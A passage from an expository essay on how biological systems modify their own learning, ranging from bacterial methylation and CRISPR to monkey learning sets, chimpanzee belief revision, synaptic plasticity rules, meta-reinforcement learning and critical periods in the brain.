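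Tumbling returns to its earlier level even while the food stays high. Without this adjustment, a cell in a rich patch would go on tumbling too little and would respond poorly to any further rise in food. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) explains that the enzyme CheR adds small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and another enzyme, CheB, removes them. The tags make the receptors more active. CheA switches on CheB, so active receptors lose their tags faster.

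The simplest model of this is

dm/dt = k(A₀ − A)

where m is the number of methyl groups on a typical receptor, A is the receptors' activity, A₀ is the resting activity, and k sets the speed. According to *Complete characterization of robust perfect adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* (2023), the model needs CheR to add tags at a rate that doesn't depend on how many receptors are available. Call that rate r. If CheB removes tags in proportion to activity, at a rate bA, then dm/dt = r − bA. This is the same equation, with k = b and A₀ = r/b.

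A₀ doesn't depend on the amount of food. Food changes A, but m stops changing only when A equals A₀. Extra tags raise activity, so each change in m moves A back towards A₀. For example, suppose A is m minus the effect of the food, A₀ is 1, and each step closes half the gap between A and A₀. The cell starts with m at 2 and a food effect of 1, so A is 1. If the food effect jumps to 1.6, A drops to 0.4. Over the next three steps, m rises to 2.3, 2.45 and 2.525, and A recovers to 0.7, 0.85 and 0.925. Eventually A returns to 1 and m settles at 2.6.

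Engineers call this integral feedback, because m adds up the past gaps between A and A₀. The methylation stays changed after the activity returns to its starting level, so it serves as a memory of how much food the cell has become used to. It also changes how the cell responds. *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* describes the receptors becoming less sensitive as food increases, so the cell responds to the percentage change. A rise from 10 units to 11 has about the same effect as a rise from 100 to 110.

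The equation is much like Rescorla and Wagner's, since in both a stored quantity changes in proportion to an error. Methylation, like the strength of an association, is a local rule, and k and A₀ stay fixed while it changes. Over hours, one could equally call methylation a passing state. CheB responds to the receptors' activity, so the cell monitors its own output in a minimal sense, but nothing in the cell represents the methyl groups or what they do.

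### Mutation, viruses and stress

Changes to the genome last longer, because a cell's descendants inherit them. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether exposure to a virus makes bacteria resistant to it, or whether some are already resistant by chance. *Isolating Escherichia coli strains for recombinant protein production* describes how they spread *E. coli* on plates containing a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, so that only resistant cells could form colonies. Some samples came from one culture, and others from many cultures grown separately.

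If contact with the phage causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of acquiring it, and separate cultures should give similar counts. If resistance comes from mutations during growth, the count depends on when a mutation happened. A mutant that appears ten divisions before the end leaves 1,024 resistant descendants, while one that appears at the last division leaves only itself. Luria and Delbrück took ten samples from a single culture and got between 13 and 26 colonies from each. Of 20 separate cultures in one experiment, 11 gave no colonies and one gave 107. Such uneven counts meant that the mutations had arisen before the cells were exposed to the phage, so the need for resistance could not have caused them.

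Luria and Delbrück were somewhat lucky in their choice of bacteria. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, note that biologists have since discovered other ways bacteria resist phages, and that a different strain might have given results that were harder to interpret.

CRISPR is one of these other defences. When a phage injects its DNA, two of the cell's proteins, Cas1 and Cas2, can capture a short piece of it, typically about thirty letters long, and insert it into a stretch of the cell's genome. The cell copies this stretch into short RNA molecules, which guide a cutting enzyme to any DNA with the same sequence. If the phage comes back, the enzyme cuts up its DNA. The cell's descendants inherit the stored piece.

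In CRISPR, unlike in Luria and Delbrück's experiment, meeting the virus both causes the change and determines its content. For this reason, *A Frameshift Mutation in wcaJ Associated with Phage Resistance in Klebsiella pneumoniae* compares CRISPR to Lamarck's theory that organisms pass on what they acquire from their environment. Many cells die before they store anything, and the proteins sometimes capture a piece of the cell's own DNA, which can lead the cell to attack itself. CRISPR changes a local rule by adding a lasting response to one sequence, but the machinery that captures and inserts DNA stays the same. The change is also blind, because the stored sequence is information about the virus and not about the cell.

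Stress can change a bacterium's DNA. The phage in Luria and Delbrück's experiment killed susceptible cells, so the experiment couldn't show how bacteria respond to stress they survive. John Cairns later studied starving *E. coli* and proposed that some of their mutations were "directed", or adaptive. According to *What is mutation?*, biologists now think he saw stress-induced mutagenesis, in which the cell's responses to stress raise its mutation rate. In the SOS response, for instance, DNA damage switches on repair genes, including some for enzymes that make many mistakes when copying damaged DNA.

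Many biologists argued that the extra mutations might be an unavoidable by-product of repair, and not something that evolution favoured. That matters less here than in evolutionary theory, since a by-product can still be self-modification. The response alters a control rule, how readily the genome changes, like the doubled learning rate in the conditioning example. But the change is blind, because nothing in the cell represents which mutations it needs. A cell that mutates ten times as often produces ten times as many mutations of every kind, both useful and harmful. So a bacterium, like Ashby's homeostat, can change itself fairly deeply without any insight into what it is changing.

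### Monkeys that learn how to learn

In a study published in 1949, the psychologist Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys 344 small problems. Each problem used a new pair of objects, and food was always under the same one. On the first trial a monkey could only guess, but the result showed which object to choose on the second. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that the monkeys chose correctly on 52 per cent of second trials in the first eight problems, hardly better than chance, and on more than 90 per cent in the last 112.

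Harlow called this a learning set. He thought "a generalized ability to learn any discrimination problem" had replaced the monkeys' hundreds of separate habits. He was wrong to doubt that they would remember the old problems. In a later experiment, four monkeys learned 72 pairs of objects and still chose correctly about 90 per cent of the time after one to seven months. But his main finding holds up, and it meets Koch's test for a deeper change because the improvement transferred to objects the monkeys had never seen.

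One explanation is that the monkeys learned a strategy called "win-stay, lose-shift", in which they stick with the first object they choose if it brings food and otherwise switch. In Medin's review, chimpanzees that had practised reversals of only one problem transferred this strategy to new problems at once. Monkeys that practised two problems for 840 trials did not, and seem to need more variety.

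Medin prefers an associative explanation, in which the monkey learns to respond to its own expectation of reward. After the first trial, seeing one object brings back an expectation of food, while seeing the other does not. The objects differ from problem to problem, but the expectation is similar each time, so a habit of approaching whatever evokes it carries over to new pairs. On this view, a learning set "need not be considered a complex abstractive process". But Medin rejects the simplest associative theory, in which reward automatically strengthens the choice that preceded it. Experienced monkeys did better after a wrong first choice than after a right one.

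The monkeys in Harlow's experiment ended up with a better procedure for using the outcome of one trial on the next, which is a change to a control rule. The experiment gives no evidence that they represented that procedure. The ability also isn't unique to primates. *"Learning to learn" in the 1940s* (Thomas, 1999), a set of notes for a talk, mentions two studies in which rats formed excellent learning sets when the problems used smells.

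### Whether monkeys know what they remember

In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) looked for a representation of this kind. Two monkeys each saw a picture and, after a delay, had to find it among four. A correct answer earned a favourite food and a wrong one earned nothing. On two-thirds of the trials, the monkey could decline the test before seeing the four pictures and take a less attractive food instead. On the rest, it had to take the test.

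If a monkey declines at random, it should do equally well on the tests it chooses and the tests it has to take. Suppose it remembers the picture 60 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses. It will get 70 per cent of forced tests right, because a quarter of its guesses succeed. If it declines exactly when it has forgotten, it will get every chosen test right. Both of Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose, though not perfect. They also declined more often when Hampton had shown them no picture.

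Eight years later, Hampton himself made the sceptics' case in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), arguing that associative learning could explain many such results. In the first animal study, a dolphin judged whether a tone was exactly 2,100 hertz or lower, and could press a third paddle to avoid a difficult trial. It mostly avoided tones just below 2,100 hertz. It may have felt unsure, or it may only have learned to press the third paddle for tones in that range. An animal might also learn to decline when it notices itself hesitating, or decline simply because it has no strong urge to choose any of the answers.

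The 2001 design deals with the last two possibilities, because the monkeys decided before they saw the answers. They also could not just have learned to decline after long delays, because after the same delay they were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they were forced to take. But an itch or a noise during the delay might have disturbed the memory and also served as a cue to decline. To deal with such cues, researchers have changed the tasks and pictures, or held back feedback until the end of a set of trials. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, conclude that simple association cannot fully explain the results, and that there is now a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their own thinking. It is still doubtful whether capuchin monkeys can, and pigeons have not reliably passed the tests.

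Some philosophers still object that a monkey could be uncertain, and act on its uncertainty, without knowing that it is uncertain. Subias and colleagues therefore distinguish procedural metacognition, which works through feelings such as confidence, from declarative metacognition, which needs concepts of knowledge and belief. Hampton's monkeys plausibly have the procedural kind, which involves some reflectivity. But declining a test isn't self-modification, because it doesn't improve the memory or change how the monkey forms memories.

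### Chimpanzees and undermined evidence

In October 2025 the psychologists Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues published a study in *Science* that comes closer to combining the two. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes five experiments, each with 15 to 23 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. In the first two, a chimpanzee received a clue about which box held food and chose a box, then received a clue favouring another box and chose again. Seeing the food was a strong clue, and hearing something rattle was a weak one.

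*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), the abstract of a later talk about this research, reports that 15 chimpanzees switched significantly more often when the first clue was the weaker one (p < .001 in both experiments). Press reports differ on how consistently the chimpanzees chose rationally. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* says they "almost always" made the rational choice. Luntz (2025), in *Chimps Can Revise Beliefs When Confronted With Conflicting Evidence. Can You?*, says they made it two to three times as often as the alternative, which would mean they chose the alternative a quarter to a third of the time.

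As Engelmann acknowledged, chimpanzees could produce these results without thinking about evidence. In the third experiment, the researchers gave strong evidence for one box, weak evidence for another and none for a third, and then took the first box away. The chimpanzees usually picked the box with weak evidence. Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence* reports that Engelmann took this to show that they had considered both clues. But an animal would make the same choice if it simply expected food to be likelier in some boxes than in others.

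The most important experiment used what philosophers call an undermining defeater, information that removes the support for a belief without supporting the opposite. After a chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled, the experimenter pulled out a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't. In a visual version, the chimpanzee thought it saw food through blurry glass, and the experimenter revealed a picture of an apple or a clear screen. The 22 chimpanzees switched boxes significantly more often after the stone or the picture (p < .001), and the effect was about as strong in both versions.

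In *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, Melis and Blakey (2025) explain that if you look in the cupboard and find no tomatoes, you can drop your belief that there are some without thinking about evidence at all. But to respond to an undermining defeater, you have to identify what your belief was based on and judge that it was misleading. If the chimpanzees responded to such a defeater, then a representation of their own reasons helped to change their belief. That would be a small case of reflective modification, since it would change only a single belief and not the way they weigh evidence.

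An associative explanation is still possible, although the leaf rules out the idea that the chimpanzees were just put off by seeing something inedible. They may have learned earlier that stones rattle, and in some associative theories a cue can lose strength when another turns out to account for the same event. The noise would then stop predicting food without the chimpanzees thinking about why they had believed there was food. Engelmann finds the behaviour "very hard to explain" without some notion of reflection. The result is difficult to reconcile with simple theories of habit, but it doesn't settle whether the chimpanzees represented their reasons as reasons.

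Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry in *Nonverbal Rationality?* about studies in which animals and infants prefer reliable informants, since these studies often use the same cues in training and testing. They tested 36 two-year-old children, 39 dogs and 21 pigs with one person who always indicated where a reward was and another who was right only half the time. Both people changed gestures twice so that subjects couldn't rely on an association with one gesture. None of the three groups trusted the unreliable person less than the reliable one, although they followed both less in later trials. Inferring someone's reliability from many trials is harder than seeing a stone, so this doesn't contradict the chimpanzee result, but it does show that some human children also fail at this kind of reflection.

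### What humans add

Children have trouble giving reasons for their beliefs until they are about five or six, according to Melis and Blakey. After that they can say what they believe, why, and what would change their minds, and other people can question any of it. Schleihauf told Scientific American that this is what makes humans special: "We give and ask for reasons." Engelmann and his colleagues likewise suggest that the main difference is social, because people can weigh evidence together and even consult thinkers who died thousands of years ago.

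Chimpanzees make some use of what others know. In another experiment in the 2026 abstract, 22 chimpanzees saw a competitor choose the opposite box. They changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did, though the result was only just significant (p = .043). But a chimpanzee can't ask the competitor what it saw or explain what is wrong with the competitor's reasoning.

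Language also makes ways of thinking much easier to pass on. Each of Harlow's monkeys needed hundreds of problems to become good at using the first trial, but one person can give another the strategy in a sentence. Harlow made a similar point in a 1944 paper that Thomas reproduces, calling it a truism that people can tell two things apart without training trials, because words can transfer the necessary set at once.

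Once someone has put a strategy into words, she can also examine it before using it. A person who knows she follows "win-stay, lose-shift" can work out that it is a bad way to pick lottery numbers, because one draw has no bearing on the next, and decide not to use it there. Nothing in the learning-set experiments suggests that a monkey can do this without going through the losing trials. People don't always do it either. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* notes that adults often form and revise everyday beliefs without consciously identifying the evidence for them.

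## How the brain changes its connections and its own rate of learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky called human brains constant, meaning that their procedures for adapting stay the same even as their wiring changes. Neuroscientists can partly test this claim. They have found that synapses follow several learning rules and that experience changes some of the quantities in those rules. Nobody has shown that a person can replace the rules themselves.

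### How a synapse gets stronger

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection from the first to the second grows stronger. In the simplest version, the strength w changes in proportion to the product of two firing rates, x for the sending neuron and y for the receiving one:

dw/dt = ηxy

Here η is the learning rate. If either neuron is silent, nothing changes.

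In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported that bursts of electrical stimulation could strengthen synapses in a rabbit's hippocampus for hours. Neuroscientists call this long-term potentiation. At many synapses it works like this:

1. The sending neuron releases glutamate, a chemical that binds to two kinds of receptor on the receiving neuron.
2. AMPA receptors open at once and produce the ordinary signal. NMDA receptors also bind glutamate, but a magnesium ion blocks them while the receiving neuron is quiet.
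3. If the receiving neuron is already strongly active, the change in its voltage pushes the magnesium out, and calcium flows in.
4. The calcium activates enzymes, including one called CaMKII, and the synapse gains AMPA receptors. The same amount of glutamate now has a larger effect.

NMDA receptors let in a lot of calcium only when both neurons are active, which is roughly what Hebb's rule requires. A smaller, longer rise in calcium tends to weaken the synapse rather than strengthen it. This weakening is called long-term depression.

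Timing also affects how a synapse changes. In many experiments, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires about 10 milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires about 10 milliseconds after. This makes sense as a way of assigning credit, because a neuron that fires too late can't have helped make the other fire.

Most of the evidence for lasting changes of this kind comes from slices of brain tissue, in which researchers repeat the same precisely timed pulses many times. According to *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns*, it is unclear how well these findings apply to behaving animals, whose neurons fire much more irregularly.

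### Learning a place in one lap

Cone and Shouval (2021) point out in *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* that a rule working over tens of milliseconds is also poorly suited to learning about events that take seconds. Some neurons in the hippocampus, called place cells, fire when an animal is in a particular spot, known as the cell's place field. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* describes neurons that had been silent for many laps of a track and then acquired place fields in a single lap.

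Neuroscientists explain this by behavioural-timescale plasticity. As a mouse runs, each recently active synapse keeps a chemical trace for a few seconds. Occasionally, input from a neighbouring region triggers a plateau potential, an unusually long electrical signal in the cell's dendrites, the branches that receive most of its input. *Synaptic memory and CaMKII* explains that a plateau on its own does not change the synapses, but it strengthens other inputs that arrived shortly beforehand, even those too weak to make the cell fire. When the mouse next reaches that part of the track, those inputs can make the cell fire.

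The rule predicts that a place field will depend on how fast the mouse was running when it formed. If a plateau strengthens inputs from the previous second, those inputs cover the last 20 centimetres of track for a mouse running at 20 centimetres per second, and the last 40 for one running at 40. The faster mouse should therefore end up with a wider place field that begins further back along the track from where the plateau occurred, and the researchers found both effects.

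In *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*, Fan, Kim and colleagues (2023) used light to activate single hippocampal cells whenever a mouse reached a chosen place in a virtual environment. This created place fields, so the cells went on to represent that place stably. The result is strong evidence that the cell's own activity helps cause the change.

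A fixed learning rule can produce a large change in one step, so such sudden learning doesn't require a change in how the brain learns. But these experiments do show that the brain has more than one learning rule, since the hippocampal rule needs neither many repetitions nor close timing between the two neurons.

### Different rules in one neuron

Different plasticity rules can operate even in the same cell. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, followed individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a movement. Over two weeks, the mice learned to press a lever for water when they heard a tone (Dolan, 2025, *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*). One fluorescent sensor showed when a synapse received glutamate, and another showed activity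 in the receiving neuron.

On the apical dendrites, which reach up towards the surface of the brain, a synapse tended to strengthen if it was active at the same time as its neighbours. On the basal dendrites, nearer the cell body, it tended to strengthen if it was active when the whole neuron fired. Only the basal pattern resembles Hebb's rule. When Wright and his colleagues stopped some of the neurons from firing, basal synapses strengthened much less but apical ones strengthened as before, so the two rules describe different processes.

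An earlier study is consistent with this, though it measured responses rather than individual synapses. In *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity* (2022), Godenzini, Shai and Palmer taught mice to fear a sound. Afterwards, the sound produced larger responses in the outermost apical branches of neurons in the auditory cortex, but not in the basal branches.

Wright told Dolan that researchers often assume a neuron follows a single rule. His result is a good reason to drop that assumption, at least for one type of neuron in one region of the mouse brain. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's claim, because a neuron could have two rules and keep both for life. Finding a rule that changes requires comparing how the same synapse responds to the same activity at different times.

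### A threshold that moves

The brain must somehow avoid the runaway changes that Hebb's rule would cause on its own. A stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron fire more, which strengthens the synapse further. *Metaplasticity framework for cross-modal synaptic plasticity in adults* notes that weakening also reinforces itself, so neurons would end up either overexcited or silent.

Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro published a solution in 1982, now known as the BCM rule:

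dw/dt = ηxy(y − θ)

The new term, θ, is a threshold. If the receiving neuron fires faster than θ, its active synapses strengthen, and if it fires more slowly, they weaken. Earlier models used a fixed threshold, but in the BCM rule θ follows the neuron's recent activity. It rises after a busy period, which makes strengthening harder, and falls after a quiet one. This kind of change in how readily synapses change is called metaplasticity.

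To see what θ does, suppose the sending neuron fires 10 times a second and η is 0.00001. The table gives the change in w per second:

| Receiving neuron's firing rate | θ = 15 (after a quiet period) | θ = 25 (after a busy period) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per second | −0.005 | −0.015 |
| 20 per second | +0.010 | −0.010 |
| 30 per second | +0.045 | +0.015 |

In the middle row, each neuron fires at the same rate in both cases, but the synapse strengthens in one case and weakens by the same amount in the other. The current firing rates alone are therefore not enough to predict which will happen.

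*A framework for plasticity implementation on the SpiNNaker neural architecture* sets θ equal to the neuron's average firing rate. This is simple, but the neuron could then settle at almost any rate, because θ would change to match it. In the original theory, θ rises more steeply than the average rate. Suppose θ is the square of the average rate, divided by 20. A neuron that averages 25 pulses a second then has a θ of about 31, so its synapses weaken and it fires more slowly. One that averages 15 has a θ of about 11, so it fires faster, and both move towards 20. This works only if θ changes fast enough to keep up with the synapses, because otherwise the neuron overshoots before θ adjusts.

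Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro wanted to explain how the visual cortex of kittens changes when one eye is covered, and some of the better evidence for a moving threshold still comes from vision. When researchers deprive animals of sight, many synapses in the visual cortex get stronger. *Cortical and Subcortical Circuits for Cross-Modal Plasticity Induced by Loss of Vision* reports that this change mainly affects connections within the cortex and depends on NMDA receptors. Both facts suggest ordinary Hebbian strengthening, made easier by a drop in the threshold θ. Researchers had first thought that each neuron was strengthening all its inputs together.

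The equation is still a simplification. *Enhanced polychronization in a spiking network with metaplasticity* describes many cellular mechanisms behind metaplasticity. These mechanisms sometimes cooperate and sometimes compete, and their balance differs between brain regions. *Molecular mechanisms of experience-dependent plasticity in visual cortex* adds that the threshold takes hours to readjust, which is slower than Hebbian changes.

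In Koch's terms, w is a local rule, and a change in θ alters the control rule that updates it. The neuron's own firing changes θ, so this is self-modification at more than the shallowest depth. A higher θ makes the neuron's synapses harder to strengthen, which helps keep its activity stable. This isn't necessarily an improvement, because it may not help the animal learn.

### Learning faster when things change

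People also adjust how fast they learn, and the right speed depends on whether the world is changing. If you think an option succeeds 75 per cent of the time and it fails once, a learning rate of 0.1 lowers your estimate to 67.5 per cent, while a rate of 0.4 lowers it to 45. The larger drop is a far too strong reaction if the true odds are stable. But if the odds suddenly fall from 80 per cent to 20, a learner with the lower rate will on average still put them at about 55 per cent after five more trials, while one with the higher rate will be down to about 25.

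Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, tested whether people adjust in this way. Eighteen people repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, only one of which was correct on each trial. For 120 trials, blue was correct 75 per cent of the time. For another 170 trials, the odds switched between 80 per cent blue and 80 per cent green every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants did this volatile phase first. The researchers fitted a learning rate to each person's choices in each phase and found that it was reliably higher in the volatile phase (t(17) = 2.91, p < .005).

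The researchers compared the participants with an ideal learner that uses Bayes's theorem to keep three running estimates: how likely blue is, how volatile that probability is, and how much the volatility itself may change. When a run of surprises raises its estimate of volatility, the learner gives more weight to each new outcome. It predicted people's choices better than simpler models did, even when they fitted two learning rates per person in the simpler models and none in the ideal one.

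In a second experiment, 18 people did a shorter version of the task in a brain scanner. As they saw each outcome, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, followed the ideal learner's estimate of volatility. People with a stronger response there had higher learning rates on average. In this shorter task, though, the difference in learning rate between the phases was only a trend and not statistically significant.

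Other researchers have often found the same effect. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, average learning rates rose from 0.39 with no volatility to 0.55 with a little and 0.75 with a lot. But in *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, adolescents and adults had lower learning rates in the volatile environment. They adapted by choosing more randomly, which helped them collect more rewards.

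People are also poor at telling real change from noise. A commuter delayed by a broken-down lorry should keep the same route tomorrow, but one delayed by new roadworks should reconsider. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, varied volatility and noise separately for 70 people. An ideal learner should learn more slowly when outcomes get noisier. The participants raised their learning rates when volatility increased, but didn't consistently lower them when noise did, and when volatility was low, noise made them learn faster. When Pulcu and Browning gave an ideal learner only coarse estimates of volatility and noise, it behaved much like the participants. Behrens's finding that people adapt almost optimally therefore seems to depend on the task.

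A person's learning rate can shift because the last few outcomes were surprising. Simoens, Verguts and Braem (2024), in *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, tested whether people can also learn which rate suits which environment. Their participants gambled in two imaginary casinos. In one, the better slot machine stayed the same throughout a block, and in the other it changed every 16 to 24 visits. The computer switched between casinos at random from trial to trial, so participants couldn't keep one learning rate for a long run of trials.

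Nobody told participants that one casino was more volatile. Still, models with a separate learning rate for each casino fitted the choices of the 36 people in the first experiment better than models with a shared rate, including one in which the rate rose after recent surprises. In a second experiment, with 51 people, the estimated probability that they learned faster from losses in the volatile casino rose from 0.81 in the first block to 0.999 in the fourth. In a third, Simoens and colleagues made both casinos equally volatile without warning and still detected a trace of the earlier difference in learning rates. So people can store a learning rate for a particular place and use it again when they return.

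### A learner that another learner builds

Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) propose that the brain acquires a better way of learning when one learning system trains another. The slower system uses dopamine, a chemical messenger whose bursts roughly signal that a reward was better than expected. Over many tasks, this system adjusts synapses in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and in connected regions. The resulting circuit can then learn a new task before its synapses change much, using only its activity to keep track of recent choices and rewards.

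They demonstrated this with an artificial neural network whose activity at each step feeds into the next, so it can retain information. They trained it on many problems that required choosing between two levers with unknown odds of reward. Then they froze its weights and gave it new problems. It still tried both levers and gradually settled on the better one. Because the weights could not change, the learning had to be in the network's activity.

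The network also reproduced the result of Behrens's experiment. It trained in environments with different amounts of volatility and then, with its weights frozen, learned faster when the odds were changing. About 37 per cent of its units tracked volatility. Its learning rates in the task were thousands of times higher than the rate of 0.00005 that the dopamine-like rule had used to adjust its weights in training.

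Wang and Kurth-Nelson used the same idea to explain how Harlow's monkeys learned to solve new object problems after a single trial. They trained 50 copies of a network on a computer version of the task. Only 14 reached top performance, and those 14 developed the same ability as the monkeys. The idea plausibly explains how hundreds of slow lessons can produce a fast learner, but these results come from simulations.

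In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in living brains. Thirsty mice licked one of two spouts for water, and the odds at the spouts changed every 60 to 80 trials. Over many sessions, the mice got better at following these changes. For 30 sessions, the researchers used light after every choice to block the protein CaMKII in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, of five mice. This stops connections from strengthening further but leaves existing ones intact. At first these mice did about as well as five control mice, but they later fell behind.

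When Hattori and colleagues blocked the same process in mice that were already experts, the mice could still adjust from trial to trial. The theory predicts this, because it holds that changes to synapses build the fast learner, which can then run without further changes. The groups were small, and the experts might still have relied on synaptic changes elsewhere in the brain or on a kind that doesn't need CaMKII. The result is still much better evidence for the theory than a resemblance between an animal and a network.

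### Whether a fixed procedure remains underneath

All these findings are compatible with the view that the brain's basic learning rules never change. θ changes according to a fixed formula, and Behrens's ideal learner adjusts its learning rate with fixed equations. Wang and Kurth-Nelson's network acquires a new way of learning through a training rule that stays the same throughout. Every apparent change in how people learn may likewise come from fixed rules they inherited.

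None of the experiments refutes this, and Ashby's argument guarantees that some unchanging description exists for people, as for anything else. Since Yudkowsky's protected level is supposed to do most of the optimising, it is more useful to ask how much of the optimising the fixed part does. In the simulations, the fixed rule makes the fast learner possible, but it doesn't by itself determine how well the system learns its next task. A new network and a trained one have the same rule for changing weights, yet only the trained one can find the better lever while its weights are frozen.

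This second learner also suits only some environments. Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained a network on problems in which one lever's odds were always the reverse of the other's, and it learned to use that pattern to find the better lever sooner. On problems without the pattern, the same strategy would presumably mislead it. The learned rule is faster than the fixed one in environments like those it was trained in, but it is less general.

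Learning to learn is therefore different from rewriting the mechanism of learning, and each can happen without the other. An expert mouse still benefits from what it has learned about learning when CaMKII is blocked, which switches off a main mechanism for strengthening its synapses. A neuron whose θ rises has a changed mechanism, but may be no better at learning. The evidence suggests that animals have a fairly stable set of synaptic rules with adjustable settings. Yudkowsky may well be right that the rules are constant, but what animals learn using them can greatly change how fast they learn later. The experiments lasted weeks at most, so they can't show that human synaptic rules stay the same from childhood to old age.

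The brain makes almost all of these changes without representing what it is changing. A neuron has a threshold but no representation of it. If the scans are a good guide, Behrens's participants represented the volatility of the rectangles, which is a fact about the world and not about their own learning rate. Simoens's participants could acquire two learning rates without knowing that they had learning rates.

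A person can do some of this reflectively. An investor who reads about noise and volatility might realise that she overreacts to single bad months, and decide to wait for a year of results before selling. She has then used a description of her own learning to change it, by adopting a policy. She can't use the same insight to lower θ in a chosen set of neurons.

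## How far an adult brain can be reorganised

Even if the rules at each synapse never change, different experiences could still produce very different brains. Pearson argues that brains aren't constant by citing braille readers' enlarged finger areas and new cells in the adult hippocampus, but neuroscientists now dispute both examples. They also dispute the broader idea behind the braille example, that a brain region can take on a job quite different from its usual one.

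### Critical periods

In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye of newborn kittens shut and reopened it several months later. The kittens saw very poorly with that eye, and the vast majority of neurons in the visual cortex on the opposite side of the brain responded only to the other eye. Closing an adult cat's eye had much less effect. Neuroscientists use the term "critical period" for a stage when experience shapes a circuit this strongly.

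Critical periods end as brakes on plasticity mature. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, name two of these brakes: inhibitory circuits, in which some neurons quieten others, and pruning, which removes surplus synapses. Other brakes are molecular. A mesh of proteins and sugars called a perineuronal net forms around many inhibitory neurons and makes their connections harder to change. A protein called Lynx1 makes neurons less responsive to acetylcholine, a chemical messenger that promotes plasticity. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues dissolved the nets in adult rats with an enzyme. When they then closed one eye, the rats' neurons shifted their responses towards the open eye, as they do in young animals.

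The brakes affect how readily synapses change, so children and adults learn somewhat differently. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's claim if "constant" means from birth to old age. He could reply that the brakes follow a fixed genetic programme. That is mostly true, although experience affects the timing. For example, animals raised in the dark stay in the critical period longer. No child chooses when a critical period ends, so this is a blind change to a control rule. Some drugs may loosen the brakes in adults, but nobody can do it just by deciding to.

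Makin and Krakauer also doubt that the kittens' cortex changed its function. Most of its neurons already receive signals from both eyes, so closing one eye only has to strengthen an existing input. In mice, researchers have followed single neurons whose responses shifted towards the open eye and then returned to their old preference once the closed eye reopened. Makin and Krakauer call a change reorganisation only if a region receives a new kind of input, does something new with it, and thereby guides behaviour.

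### Sending vision to the auditory cortex

A series of experiments on ferrets comes closest to meeting that definition. Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound to the cortex. When the animals were adults, patches of their auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, as patches of visual cortex do. The connections within the auditory cortex had also come to resemble those of visual cortex, although the surgeons had not touched them.

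The researchers then trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. After the researchers destroyed the usual visual relay, the ferrets could still recognise lights as lights. They largely lost this ability when the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

Makin and Krakauer accept that the input was new, but point out that the ferrets only had to detect a light, which doesn't require a map of angles. They think the auditory cortex was doing the general job of picking out signals, but on unfamiliar material. Sur's team had similarly suggested that the primary sensory areas all perform much the same operations. This view seems right about the behaviour, but it understates the change in the ferrets' auditory cortex, which developed a map of visual angles that a normal one lacks. At least in newborns, then, different input can produce a substantially different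 circuit. The ferrets didn't choose the input, however, and it reached the auditory cortex only because of surgery.

Brain damage before or soon after birth is a more natural test. Some children who have a stroke in the left hemisphere, which is usually dominant for language, go on to speak normally using the matching areas on the right. Those areas already take part in language in most people, so they only have to expand an existing role. Most babies who have such strokes develop lifelong disabilities, which would be surprising if any region of the young cortex could take on any job.

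### People who are blind from birth

In people blind from birth, the visual cortex becomes active when they read braille, listen to complex sounds or use language. To test whether this activity helps with these tasks, researchers have disrupted it with magnetic pulses through the skull. In one study, pulses over the back of the head doubled the number of mistakes blind people made when reading braille. In another, pulses interfered with their processing of word meanings. Marina Bedny, a psychologist who studies blindness, has argued that human cortex is "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, meaning that the same area could take on any of many unrelated functions.

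Makin and Krakauer interpret the evidence differently. The pulses can affect areas beyond their target, and they disrupted braille reading more when aimed at the visual cortex than at the region that handles touch from the reading hand, which would be odd if the visual cortex were only helping with touch. Most of the activity is also in higher visual areas, which respond to some touch and sound in sighted people too. For example, when sighted people learn braille, they activate an area that normally recognises printed words.

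These higher areas also seem to keep their specialities. Researchers have compared activity patterns for different kinds of objects in blind people, who heard sounds, and sighted people, who saw pictures. The kinds of objects that produced similar patterns in one group tended to do so in the other. So an area can do much the same job with information from the ears as from the eyes.

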